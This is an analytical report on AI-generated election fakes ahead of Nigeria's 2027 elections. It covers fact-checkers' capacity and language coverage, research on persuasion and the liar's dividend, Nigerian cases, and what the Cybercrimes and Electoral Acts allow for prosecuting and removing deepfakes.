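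The coalition has since opened situation rooms, where its members monitor and check claims together, for the governorship elections in Edo in 2024 and in Ekiti and Osun this year. Journalists, researchers, social media monitors and open-source investigators staff the rooms, and the public can send in claims through WhatsApp, according to the Nigerian Fact-checkers' Coalition's *LIVE-CHECK* (2026). For the Osun election, Africa Check and the Digital Africa Research Lab also sent people to the state to report to the rooms in Abuja and Lagos, according to RoundCheck's *NFC opens situation rooms, warns of misinformation ahead of Osun governorship election* (2026).

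Those elections were held in one state at a time. On 16 January, 36 states and the capital territory will vote at once, and the coalition cannot send observers everywhere. If it keeps to the same two cities, it will have no room in the South East, the zone that worries SBM most. Its total strength for 2027 doesn't seem to be public.

AI fakes add to fact-checkers' work but are far from all of it. They make up nearly a quarter of the claims checked by the British charity Full Fact, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). Nigerian groups may see a different mix, but they must also divide their time between deepfakes, old photographs with new captions and invented quotations. Fatimah Quadri of FactCheckHub told TechCabal that misinformation often travels faster than corrections, so her group also tries prebunking, which means giving voters accurate information before a false claim arrives.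 INEC also has plans for AI monitoring, which Suleiman describes in *INEC sets up AI unit to combat election misinformation* (2026).

Software can speed up some fact-checking. MyAIFactChecker, built by the Nigerian group FactCheckAfrica, assesses written claims in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba within 30 seconds, according to Tech Economy's *MyAIFactChecker fact checks information in three main Nigerian languages in 30 seconds*. When TechCabal covered the tool in 2025, it could not check for fake audio, images or video, though its makers were working on that.

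### Do they work mainly in English?

SBM's claim that fact-checkers operate "predominantly in English" is right about Dubawa, the group for which there is the best evidence. An outside assessor for the IFCN described English as the main language of Dubawa's website. The assessor also noted that Dubawa publishes checks in African languages, so SBM goes too far when it calls the lack of local-language work "more of a vacuum than a gap".

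Dubawa's Hausa archive has nearly 600 items, on 59 pages of about ten each. Judging by their order, about 390 have appeared since mid-December 2023, or at least ten a month. Some are advice articles rather than fact-checks. The archive also covers elections. In February 2023, just before the presidential vote, Dubawa published a Hausa fact-check of a TikTok user's claim that Tinubu had told his supporters to seize ballot boxes. Dubawa's Yoruba archive has about 120 items, at least one of which is in Hausa.

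Fact-checks published in Hausa may still get few readers. Ten Hausa items from December 2023 show 57 views in total on Dubawa's website. The true number is probably higher, because the counter may have started long after the articles appeared. But people who need a fact-check in Hausa are unlikely to browse an English-language site for it.

From December 2022, Dubawa sent audio fact-checks in Hausa and Igbo to WhatsApp groups, after volunteers had signed people up in markets and places of worship, according to Anipah in *Dubawa launches community verification fact-checking service with IFCN, Meta support*. Members could request a check by voice message, so they did not need to read or write. The service looks well suited to the people SBM worries about, including Igbo speakers in the South East. Dubawa planned to run it for six months, and it isn't clear whether it continued.

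TheCable's foundation has launched a service called Pidgin Check for similar reasons. Its director of projects, Mayowa Tijani, told TheCable that most of the videos driving misinformation on Facebook and WhatsApp are in Pidgin. This finding comes from the foundation's own data, but if it is roughly right, a service in Pidgin could matter more than another in English.

SBM's point that fact-checking starts in English is stronger. Many of Dubawa's Hausa items appear beside an English headline, which suggests that staff translate finished English checks. These translations help Hausa speakers read about claims that an English-speaking editor has already noticed, but they don't address Hausa voice notes that no editor has heard. Financial Nigeria reported a warning from the consultancy Bloomwit Africa that stories often break in Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo before they reach English. ICIR has built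 NativeAI, a tool that transcribes and translates speech in local languages and accents, which could help monitors find such claims sooner. Someone would still need to send in recordings from private WhatsApp groups, because outside monitors can't listen to them.

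## What AI-generated fakes do to votes and to trust

TechCabal reports that SBM concedes there is little evidence that AI-generated content alone changes votes. But a fake can also do harm by keeping people from voting, provoking violence, or making people doubt true information, including the election result.

### Changing votes

The clearest Nigerian attempts to win votes with AI are probably flattering pictures of crowds. On 15 November Dada Olusegun, a media aide to President Tinubu, posted a picture on X that purported to show a large crowd at the president's campaign event in Plateau State the day before. Users accused him of sharing an AI-generated image, and one posted a video of empty seats at the same venue, according to allAfrica's *Tinubu's Aide Allegedly Shares Ai-Generated Image of Plateau Campaign Rally* (2026). A big crowd makes a candidate look like a winner, which appeals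 to some voters and to local leaders who may bring other people's votes with them. But this picture also drew attention to the empty seats, so it may have done Tinubu more harm than good.

A fake would need a very large effect to change a presidential result. Tinubu beat Atiku Abubakar by about 1.8 million votes in 2023. The most-viewed fake Dubawa recorded got 871,000 views. If a fake about Tinubu got that many views, each from a different voter, and one viewer in a hundred switched from Tinubu to Atiku, Tinubu's lead would shrink by about 17,400 votes, or 1%.

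State elections can be much closer than presidential ones. In 2018 the winning candidate for governor of Osun won by 482 votes, so a well-aimed fake could matter more in one of February's state elections than in the presidential one.

### The case that fears are exaggerated

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed evidence from the 2024 elections and earlier research on persuasion. They concluded that people had overestimated generative AI's influence on election outcomes. Their main reason is that mass persuasion is difficult whoever writes the message, and producing content more cheaply with AI does not make people notice it. Voters already have loyalties and interests, they see many competing messages, and most never see any particular fake.

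Older field experiments support this. Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 of them in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate. Nigerian voters might be easier to persuade, because Nigerian parties are weaker than American ones and politicians often switch between them. But Dunning and colleagues (2019) coordinated seven trials in six countries, including Benin, Burkina Faso and Uganda, and found that giving voters accurate information about politicians' performance had no overall effect on how they voted.

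*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines every case in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. Kapoor and Narayanan identified the purpose of each case and estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI. Half of the cases were not deceptive. In Venezuela, for instance, journalists used AI presenters to hide their identities from the government. The deceptive half would have been cheap to reproduce without AI.

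Three deceptions from Nigeria's current campaign support the point about cost, since each needed only a video and a false or missing caption. Africa Check's *Video of Nigeria's APM Event Falsely Shared As Rally* (2026) explains that someone passed off a concert by supporters of Oyo State's governor as a rally for Atiku. allAfrica's *Old Video of Nigerian Politician Ned Nwoko Campaigning* (2026) reports that others presented a 2023 clip of the politician campaigning for Atiku as new. allAfrica's *Interview With Former Vice Chair of Nigeria's Ruling APC* (2026) reports that a 2024 interview about whether the ruling party could win without rigging circulated again this July without its context.

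Kapoor and Narayanan think it is more useful to ask why people want misinformation than how much of it there is. The security expert Bruce Schneier agrees, and suggests in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that people share political material partly to signal which side they are on. If he is right, most people who share a fake about Tinubu already oppose him, and the fake loses him few votes.

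Many campaigners also do not want to deceive. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) draws on interviews with political consultants and influencers in India, and with journalists, fact-checkers and officials in India and Taiwan. The consultants and influencers often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to praise their own side, because a hidden attack on a rival could bring legal trouble and damage their reputation. These risks probably deter known consultants more than anonymous accounts, which posted several of Nigeria's fakes.

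The sceptics' evidence has gaps. A list of known cases leaves out fakes that nobody detected or that stayed in private chats. Kapoor and Narayanan classified the purpose and cost of each fake but did not measure whether it changed anyone's vote. Calvet-Bademunt notes that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI altered the 2024 results it examined in Europe. Findings like this are better at ruling out large effects than small ones, because a shift of a few tenths of a point would be almost impossible to detect in an election result.

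### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Recent African elections reveal little about the effect of fakes because governments interfered so heavily. Tanzania's authorities kept the main opposition candidates off the ballot and disrupted internet access on election day in October 2025. President Samia Suluhu Hassan took almost 98% of the official vote. Uganda's regulator ordered an internet shutdown two days before the vote in January 2026. Any effect fakes had in these countries was small compared with that of state interference. Nigeria's election is far more open, so voters' opinions, and anything that sways them, should matter more.

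The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa’s strongmen stay in power* describes how African regimes increasingly use AI-generated material to try to look more popular. This is closer to the exaggerated rally crowds in Nigeria than to the attack deepfakes that SBM emphasises. Its effect on public opinion is hard to separate from the effects of censorship and state television.

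Two elections elsewhere are clearer cases. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake imitated the national broadcaster's news and showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with 63% of the vote, so if the fake lost her any votes, they were too few to change the result. On the eve of a city election in Buenos Aires in May 2025, a deepfake showed Argentina's former president Mauricio Macri telling supporters to abandon his own party's candidate for another. His party came third with about 16%, but polls had already put it behind its two main rivals, so the result does not show that the fake worked.

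In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) accept that AI did not cause the catastrophe some people feared in 2024, but warn against taking this as a sign of stability. Their warning is reasonable, because the tools have improved and the strongest evidence that AI can persuade voters dates from 2025.

### Chatbots that argue with voters

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and participants rated the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The researchers put the larger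 effect at about four times that of typical political advertisements in the previous two presidential elections. In similar experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* the same month. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The most persuasive set-up shifted opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. The chatbots were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

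These results seriously challenge the view that nothing changes voters' minds. But they come from people who had agreed, for payment, to spend several minutes in a political conversation. A fake clip is usually over in seconds, makes the same claim to everyone, and cannot reply to a viewer's objections. A chatbot can find out why a particular voter distrusts a candidate and answer that concern. Hackenburg and colleagues tested part of this difference by giving some people a written message instead, and found that a conversation with the same model was between 41% and 52% more persuasive.

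A clip has one advantage over a chatbot, which is that it appears to be evidence that something happened. A voter might discount a chatbot's argument that Tinubu profits from insecurity but be shocked by a clip in which he seems to say so. The chatbot experiments therefore don't show how well deepfakes persuade, and the weak record of deepfakes is little guide to what chatbots could do.

A Nigerian party that wanted to use chatbots would need to get voters to talk to the chatbots. WhatsApp is a natural place for this because people already have conversations there. There seems to be no public evidence that any party is doing this, although outsiders would find it hard to notice private conversations.

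A related fear is that AI accounts could work together. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., 2026) describes networks of AI agents that keep lasting identities, join online communities and adapt to how people respond. Hundreds of such accounts could make an unpopular opinion look common. In Legit.ng's *How Malicious AI Networks Will Threaten Nigeria's 2027 Elections*, digital rights expert Wale Bakare applies the idea to Nigeria and says the country is dangerously unprepared. Both pieces warn about what the technology makes possible and don't measure what it has done. The warning is plausible because parties already pay influencers, and AI accounts would be cheaper.

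### Keeping people from voting

A fake can probably keep a supporter at home more easily than it can turn that person into an opponent, because it only has to confuse or frighten them for one day. The standard example is from January 2024, when up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary, according to Calvet-Bademunt. Biden still won the primary easily.

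The most plausible Nigerian version is a fake announcement that the election has been postponed. In 2019 INEC announced a one-week delay to the presidential election only about five hours before polling stations were due to open. A fake recording of INEC's chairman, Joash Amupitan, announcing another delay in the early hours of 16 January would sound believable to anyone who remembers 2019. An expert cited by the Southern African Times imagines criminals using a deepfake of the chairman to cause chaos. INEC could deny the announcement within minutes, but many people would hear the fake first, and some would not believe the denial.

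Fakes that frighten voters could keep more people at home than fakes that confuse them. In March 2023, before the governorship election in Lagos, a video showed Musiliu Akinsanya, a powerful transport boss, telling Igbo residents who would not vote for the ruling party to stay at home. The video was real, and he later called the remark a joke. Someone could now use AI to fake a similar threat in any local strongman's voice. The Centre for Democracy and Development (CDD), which tracked the 2023 elections, found that disinformation exploited ethnic and religious divisions, suppressed votes and incited hostility, according to Culture Custodian.

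A threat can be even simpler to make, since a voice-over and a caption can make a line of cars look like an approaching gang. On 7 August this year, eight days before the Osun governorship election, a video went viral that allegedly showed the Edo State governor's convoy arriving in Osun's capital. The voice-over and caption told "those who threatened" the visitors that they had now come, and that actions should speak louder than words, according to CDD Fact Check's *Does video show Monday Okpebholo of Edo State arriving in Osun State* (2026).

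There is good evidence from Nigeria that intimidation reduces turnout. Before the 2007 elections, Collier and Vicente tested a campaign against political violence in randomly chosen communities, with town meetings, street theatre and door-to-door visits (*Votes and Violence*, 2014). People there felt less threatened than people in comparison areas, and turnout was higher, so a believable threat can probably keep people from voting. The study did not test fakes. Only about 27% of registered voters took part in 2023, so fakes would add to a problem whose causes mostly predate them.

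### Provoking violence

A fake needs a much smaller audience to provoke violence than to win an election. Development Diaries' *Nigeria Wants to Fight AI Deepfakes Before 2027* points out that a fabricated video about one ethnic group in Plateau State can do damage without convincing the whole country, since a few dozen angry people may be enough.

Plateau has already seen something like this without AI. In 2018 BBC reporters investigated false pictures that spread on Facebook after a massacre in the state. One gruesome clip, supposedly of the victims, was several years old and came from the Republic of Congo. Men then dragged motorists from their cars and killed them, and police told the BBC that the false images had contributed. The massacre was real and might have led to revenge anyway, so it is hard to say how many deaths the pictures caused. The AI video that Enoche saw in 2025, of soldiers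 guarding cattle after the Yelwata killings, was also dangerous because it reached people who were already grieving and angry.

In September a quotation circulated in which the Senate president, Godswill Akpabio, supposedly promised to make northerners suffer if Tinubu lost. ThisDay's *Akpabio Challenges Authors of Alleged Anti-North Comment to Produce Evidence* (2026) reports that his office called it a fabrication meant to inflame ethnic feeling and challenged the people sharing it to produce a recording, a date or a venue. The challenge was sensible, since a real speech normally leaves traces. In Oyo State, Olawuyi reported, Florence Ajimobi's office said that a video of her declaring "war" on the Peoples Democratic Party was a deepfake with altered lips and voice. Her office offered its own word, which may well be true but is not independent evidence.

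Real politicians can be just as inflammatory. On 23 October Ovie Omo-Agege, a former deputy Senate president who is running for the Senate again, told a crowd that "we will kill" anyone who rigged the election (Elijah (2026), in *CSOs, Activists Fault Omo-Agege On Death Threat Over Poll Rigging*). People who have heard a real politician say this will find it easier to believe a cloned voice that makes a similar threat.

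### Dismissing genuine evidence

Politicians can gain by calling genuine evidence fake, as Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real misconduct by a politician from a written report or a video. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. Others read an apology or were shown no response.

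One kind of denial created uncertainty, for example by saying that nobody can tell what is true any more. Another accused opponents of a smear and called on supporters to rally round. Both increased support for the politician after a written report, even among people from the other party, and worked better than apologising or staying silent. They had little effect against video, and they did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

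The result for video is reassuring, but the researchers did these experiments before today's video generators existed. Viewers who have since seen many convincing fakes may accept a denial more readily. In Nigeria, many people hear about a video from a friend or on the radio without watching it, so they are more like the participants who read a written report.

Nigeria has at least one well-documented case. In January 2026 a TikTok video appeared to show Senator Adams Oshiomhole massaging a woman's foot in a private jet, soon after critics attacked him for saying food was becoming too cheap. His office said the video was AI-generated. According to allAfrica, the office claimed that the clip showed inconsistencies on close inspection and called for urgent regulation of social media. DUBAWA's *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated* (2026) rated the denial false. The Whistler's *Viral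 Oshiomhole Foot-Massage Video Not AI-Generated* reached the same conclusion.

DUBAWA's evidence is good but less decisive than its headline suggests. One detector, Attestiv, found no trace of AI, but a second gave an inconclusive result. The fact-checkers saw consistent lighting and none of the blurred fingers or reflections common in fakes. The woman who had posted the video, a South African influencer, wrote on Instagram that it "wasn't AI". DUBAWA concludes only that the video is "likely real". The denial still persuaded some people. Of those whose reactions DUBAWA quotes, two accepted that the video was fake and two mocked the senator's office.

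### The lawmaker and the rally

In November Akintunde Babatunde, who directs the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development in Abuja, told Deutsche Welle that a lawmaker had made inflammatory remarks at a campaign rally and then claimed the clips were manipulated. The article, which allAfrica republished, does not name the lawmaker. He was probably Francis Fadahunsi, a senator from Osun State and a member of Tinubu's party. Omo-Agege's threat is more recent, but he is not a sitting senator and does not seem to have denied making it.

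In August, a few days before the Osun election, a video showed Fadahunsi speaking in Yoruba to party supporters in the town of Ilesa. He accused members of the rival Accord Party of killing people there, compared the party's yellow cap to "the cap of an animal", and told his supporters to kill Accord members in return, according to Premium Times' *Police Invite Osun's APC Senator Over Viral Threat* (2026).

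Fadahunsi responded that the singer Davido and another critic had circulated less than two minutes of a 24-minute speech, "deliberately edited" to distort it. By his account in ThisDay's *Fadahunsi* (2026), he had said his party would retaliate if the killing of its members did not stop, even on election day. His other explanation was that he wanted supporters to "kill" Accord with votes. allAfrica's *Lawyer Demands Prosecution of Fadahunsi Over Alleged Call to Kill Accord Supporters* (2026) reported that police questioned and released him, and that the National Human Rights Commission called for his arrest.

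No fact-checker seems to have published a verdict on the clip. The full speech would show whether the missing 22 minutes change its meaning. Fadahunsi's explanations make the denial look weak, since one still contains a threat of violence and the other seems to accept that he used the word "kill". He also never claimed that anyone had used AI. A short extract can mislead even when no words are altered, and politicians were complaining about that long before deepfakes. The Oshiomhole case is therefore a better Nigerian example of the AI liar's dividend than the one Babatunde chose.

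On 28 November, Ibrahim Kabir Masari, Tinubu's adviser on political matters, dismissed viral videos of crowds chanting against the president as AI fabrications, according to NigerianEye's *Masari Dismisses Anti-Tinubu Chants as AI-Generated, Defends Islamic Clerics* (2026). He may be right about some of them, but nobody independent seems to have checked. Two weeks earlier, a presidential aide had faced accusations over an AI-generated crowd. A campaign can use AI to fake crowds of its own supporters, and can also dismiss real footage of its opponents' supporters as AI-generated.

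A similar episode occurred in the United States in 2024, when a false claim went viral that photographs of a large crowd for Kamala Harris were fake. The Atlantic Council (2024) notes that thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own pictures. Such evidence makes rallies relatively easy to confirm.

### Trust in the result

Fakes about the vote count could do damage even after voting ends. Dapo Olorunyomi, publisher of Premium Times, warned in September that people were increasingly using AI to fabricate election results, according to allAfrica's *AI-Generated Fake Results, Deepfakes Could Fuel 2027 Election Misinformation* (2026). A forger could already alter one polling unit's result sheet with ordinary software, but AI makes it practical to produce hundreds of sheets with different handwriting, or to fake a video of officials changing the figures.

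Fake result sheets would be most effective between the vote and INEC's announcement, a wait of about four days in 2023. If they showed Peter Obi ahead and INEC then declared Tinubu the winner, some voters would take the official result as proof of rigging. A working results portal would be the best defence. If it failed as it did in 2023, voters would have few official figures to check the fakes against. Genuine problems also help forgers, and the apparently AI-generated photographs in INEC's preliminary voter register have already given people a reason for doubt.

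In *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (2021), Berlinski and colleagues showed Americans unfounded allegations of fraud in the 2018 midterm elections. The allegations reduced confidence in elections, especially among Trump's supporters, and fact-checks did not measurably restore it. Nigerians started with less confidence in their elections than most Americans had at the time, so their confidence may have less room to fall. But Nigerians who already expect rigging will need little persuading that it happened if their candidate loses.

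### Whether the alarm does harm

Warnings about fakes can damage trust. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow gave Americans general warnings about deepfakes and then showed them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to disbelieve the videos, including genuine ones, but no better at telling real from fake. Such disbelief could help a politician dismiss real footage of misconduct.

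*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) found a similar problem with more familiar remedies. It tested fact-checks, media-literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation on about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. People became less likely to believe false statements, but also less likely to believe true ones.

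How much this matters depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a voter sees 100 political videos, five of them fake, and a general warning makes the voter 10 percentage points less likely to believe each one. On average, the warning prevents half a false belief and nine or ten true ones. A fake about a massacre could do more harm than ten wrongly doubted speeches, so counting beliefs is not enough to judge a warning. But when most videos are genuine, a warning that people cannot act on is a poor trade-off.

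Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found in an American experiment that alarmist accounts of disinformation lowered people's satisfaction with democracy and increased their support for restricting online speech (*Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, 2024). Simon and Altay raise similar concerns about public debate in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* (2025). SBM's headline that two-thirds of Nigerians are "alarmed" could therefore add slightly to the distrust that worries the firm, though no experiment seems to have tested such messages in Nigeria.

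Specific warnings should carry less of this risk. Before 16 January, INEC could tell voters exactly where it would announce a postponement and advise them to ignore any announcement that appears only in a forwarded recording. People could act on that advice without doubting everything else they hear.

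## What Nigerian law forbids and how it is enforced

Nigeria's main weakness in dealing with AI-generated fakes is that nobody has a clear, quick way to get one taken down. SBM Intelligence calls the country's legal framework "structurally unprepared" for such fakes, partly because the Cybercrimes Act predates deepfakes. The Act's age is a weak argument, since a law against forgery doesn't have to name the tools used. Several existing offences would cover a cloned voice.

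To separate the two problems, suppose that on Thursday 14 January 2027, two days before the presidential vote, an anonymous TikTok account posts a recording in which a candidate's cloned voice boasts of bribing election officials. By evening, people are forwarding it on WhatsApp.

### Who could face charges under the Cybercrimes Act

The offence that fits best is computer-related forgery, which SBM's summary does not mention. Under Section 13 of the National Assembly's *Cybercrimes (Prohibition, Prevention, Etc.) Act, 2015*, a person commits it by entering or altering data on a computer, intending that the "inauthentic data will be considered or acted upon as if it were authentic", which is close to a definition of a deepfake. The penalty is at least three years in prison, a fine of at least ₦7 million (roughly $5,000), or both.

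On a plain reading of section 13, a person who makes the fake on their own laptop is guilty. The section applies to someone who "knowingly accesses any computer or network" and, unlike the Act's offences of unlawful access and interception, does not require them to act without authorisation. A defence lawyer could argue that the word "accesses" shows the section is aimed at hackers, and no Nigerian court seems to have tested the plain reading on a deepfake.

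The Act also punishes anyone who "fraudulently impersonates another entity or person, living or dead" with one of several listed aims, according to the text reproduced by ICT Policy Africa. One of these aims is to disadvantage the person impersonated, which is the purpose of the recording in the example.

Police and prosecutors have more often used section 24, usually called the cyberstalking offence. It once covered "grossly offensive" messages and false ones meant to cause "annoyance" or "needless anxiety", according to the law firm FOLEGAL's comparison of the old and new wording. An amendment that took effect on 28 February 2024 removed those words. Apart from pornography, the section now covers messages that the sender knows are false and sends to cause "a breakdown of law and order" or put lives at risk. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a ₦7 million fine, according to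 Nairametrics' *SERAP asks ECOWAS Court to repeal Section 24 of Nigeria’s Cybercrimes Act* (2025).

The new wording makes section 24 a poor fit for the example. The maker knew the recording was false, but probably wanted to take votes away from the candidate, not to start a riot. Prosecutors would have a much better case if the cloned voice told supporters to attack another ethnic group.

The Act's wording distinguishes between someone who makes a deepfake and someone who believes it and passes it on, although Development Diaries argues that it doesn't do so clearly. Forgery applies to the person who made or altered the file, and section 24 requires the sender to know that the message is false. But a court examines what a suspect knew only after the police have acted. The man they arrested over the Tinubu voice notes had only shared the clip, according to his parents.

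### What the Electoral Act adds

Section 127 of the *Electoral Act, 2026*, which became law on 18 February 2026, makes it an offence to publish a false statement about "the personal character or conduct of a candidate" that is calculated to harm the candidate's chances. Prosecutors must prove that the publisher had no reasonable grounds to believe the statement, but not that the publisher knew it was false. A person who forwards a convincing recording might have such grounds, but probably not after reading a fact-check of it.

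Lawmakers did not write this offence with AI in mind. The wording is the same as in the 2022 Act, which the Nigerian policy group PLAC reproduces in *Section 123* (2022). The maximum fine was ₦100,000 under the 2010 Act, according to INEC's *Electoral Offences and Penalties* (2019), and is now ₦200,000. Because the naira has fallen, the new maximum is worth less than $200, while the old one was worth more than $600 in 2010. The court can also impose six months in prison.

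Whether the Electoral Act covers a cloned voice depends heavily on what the voice says.

| What the cloned voice says | Closest offence in the Electoral Act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate is withdrawing | False statement of withdrawal, section 127(b) | ₦200,000 and six months |
| The candidate has bribed officials | False statement about character or conduct, section 127(c) | ₦200,000 and six months |
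| Voting has moved to another day | Using "a fraudulent device or contrivance" to stop people voting, section 132(c) | ₦2 million or three years |
| Thugs will beat people who vote for a rival | Threatening voters, section 132(b) | ₦2 million or three years |
| The candidate will double the price of petrol | Probably none | None |

The gap in the last row matters because a fake promise could lose a candidate more votes than a fake confession. An AI-generated picture of a huge rally is probably also legal under this Act, since it isn't a statement about anyone's character or conduct. The forgery offence in the Cybercrimes Act could apply to all of these fakes.

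Section 100 sets a stricter rule for polling day and the 24 hours before it. It bans anyone from circulating material for or against a candidate, whether or not it is true, through "any print or electronic media whatsoever called". If WhatsApp counts as electronic media, everyone who forwards the recording on the Friday before the vote to hurt the candidate commits an offence, and so does a voter who sends friends an honest endorsement. The minimum fine is ₦3 million, 15 times the maximum for lying about a candidate. Millions of people could break this rule without knowing it, so the authorities could enforce it against only a few people of their choosing.

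### INEC's rules for parties

INEC's *Regulations and Guidelines for Political Parties* (2026) cover party registration, operations, primaries, campaigns, finances, disputes and deregistration, but do not mention AI. The campaign rules in Part 4 count "internet and social media networks" as places where campaigning happens. They ban abusive language and "any form of hate speech", but a deepfake that contains neither does not break these bans.

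Campaigns must also follow the parties' own code of conduct and any rules from the National Broadcasting Commission (NBC), which licenses radio and television. The code is of some use against official campaign teams, because a party can complain about a rival that has also signed it, but it does not bind the anonymous TikTok account in the example. The penalties for abusive campaigning in section 96 of the Electoral Act are also aimed at parties, aspirants and candidates, not their supporters.

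INEC could fill part of this gap without waiting for the National Assembly. The Electoral Act requires candidates and parties to campaign under rules that the commission sets, and clause 52 of the guidelines lets INEC supplement them at any time. It could issue a short rule requiring campaigns to label realistic AI material. The rule would have little force, though, because section 99 of the Act penalises unfair allocation of media time but not breaches of INEC's campaign rules in general.

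### Who could have the recording removed

A candidate who hears the recording at noon on Thursday has about 44 hours before voting is due to start at 8:30 on Saturday morning. None of the Electoral Act's rules on campaigning or false statements lets INEC, or anyone else, order a platform to take the recording down. INEC can report it to TikTok as any user can, perhaps through a faster channel, and TikTok then decides under its own rules whether to remove it.

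The Cybercrimes Act gives the police slightly more power. Service providers must help law enforcement, including by cutting off services that an offender uses to commit a crime. The police could use this to have the original account closed, but it is poorly suited to removing thousands of copies from other people's accounts. Under a code of practice from the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), platforms are also supposed to act quickly when an authorised agency reports unlawful content. The code has less legal force than a statute, and an official would still have to decide that the recording was unlawful.

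The candidate could go to court instead. Defamation law lets a person sue anyone who publishes a damaging falsehood about them, and a judge can grant an urgent temporary order after hearing only one side. A well-prepared legal team might get one on Friday. Judges in the English legal tradition, which Nigeria follows, hesitate to silence a publisher who promises to prove the statement true, but an anonymous poster is unlikely to appear in court to do so. A foreign company would then have to receive the order and be willing to obey it before Saturday morning.

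In allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026), Adetokunbo Abiola writes that no defamation law assigns blame for a lie created by a generative model. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a person who uses software to invent a confession and then publishes it is responsible for it, just as they would be for a forged letter. But finding that person is difficult. Defamation is also a crime in much of Nigeria, but a criminal charge wouldn't remove the recording either.

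The candidate could also use the Data Protection Act 2023. A recording that identifies a living person is personal data, whether or not it is accurate, and the Act gives people rights to have such data corrected or erased. The Act can therefore apply to a synthetic recording, although Innonews' *How Nigeria Can Stop AI From Editing Our Democracy Into A Lie* describes it as silent on synthetic media. The candidate could complain to the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, which can investigate and issue orders, but this procedure is better suited to an ordinary dispute, such as one with a bank, than to a two-day emergency. The Act also exempts purely personal use and some journalism, so many of the people who shared the recording could claim an exemption.

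The broadcasting code, which requires accuracy and forbids inciting disorder, applies if a radio station plays the recording. Stations can lose their licences, which makes them more cautious than people who post anonymously. The NBC's power to punish stations is uncertain. In May 2023 the Federal High Court ruled that the NBC could not fine them, because only a court may impose a fine.

The government also has a much blunter option, which is to block a whole platform. In June 2021 it had telecoms companies block Twitter nationwide, days after Twitter deleted a post by President Buhari. The block lasted seven months, and the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled in 2022 that it was unlawful. Blocking TikTok on the eve of an election would stop the original post but also hide every correction on TikTok. Neither a block nor a perfect removal order would remove the copies in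 encrypted WhatsApp chats.

### How long a prosecution takes

Speed matters less for punishment than for removal, as long as people expect punishment to come eventually, but Nigeria's record gives them little reason to expect it. Under section 148 of the Electoral Act, INEC's own lawyers or lawyers it appoints prosecute electoral offences. INEC's then chairman, Mahmood Yakubu, said in 2022 that prosecutors had filed 125 cases since the 2015 general election and won 60 convictions. Those cases covered every kind of electoral offence. According to Abiola, the fake Atiku recording of 2023 led to investigations but no prosecution.

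The police acted faster on the Tinubu voice notes, making an arrest nine days after the video appeared. At that pace, an arrest over the recording in the example would come on 23 January, a week after the vote. An opposition candidate might wait longer, because the Tinubu case involved a sitting president whose staff had publicly demanded action.

The targeted candidate could also challenge the result but would probably fail. Only candidates and parties can bring an election petition, and the only grounds are corrupt practices, breaches of the Act, or the winner's failure to get a majority of lawful votes. Section 139 protects a result if the election followed the Act in substance and any breach did not substantially affect the outcome. The petitioner would therefore have to show how many votes the recording changed, which researchers with far better data have struggled to do. A petition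 on any other ground costs the petitioner at least ₦10 million and the lawyer at least ₦5 million.

Judges have 180 days to decide a petition, so a ruling on the presidential election could come as late as August 2027, after the winner takes office on 29 May.

### The pending bills

SBM criticises the bill to create an AI commission for containing no enforcement provisions. If SBM is right, the commission could write standards and advise ministries but could not force a platform to act. Either way, the commission would make no difference to the 2027 elections, because a new agency needs a budget, staff and an office before it can handle a complaint.

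The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill was further along. THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) reported on 9 July that the bill was at its third reading. Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate committee on ICT and cybersecurity, expected it to become law within weeks. Abiola's analysis, published at the end of October, still described a "regulatory void", with a national AI strategy and a draft AI code of practice from NITDA. This suggests the bill had not yet changed much, if it had passed at all.

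Most of the bill concerns electronic contracts, digital signatures and moving government services online. It would also sort AI systems into four or five categories, with different requirements for deploying each. Rules like these apply to companies that supply AI, including foreign ones, and might eventually push the makers of voice-cloning software to add safeguards. But Salisu described nothing aimed at election fakes, and rules for suppliers would be hard to apply to a person who runs free software at home.

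### Stricter rules and the risk to critics

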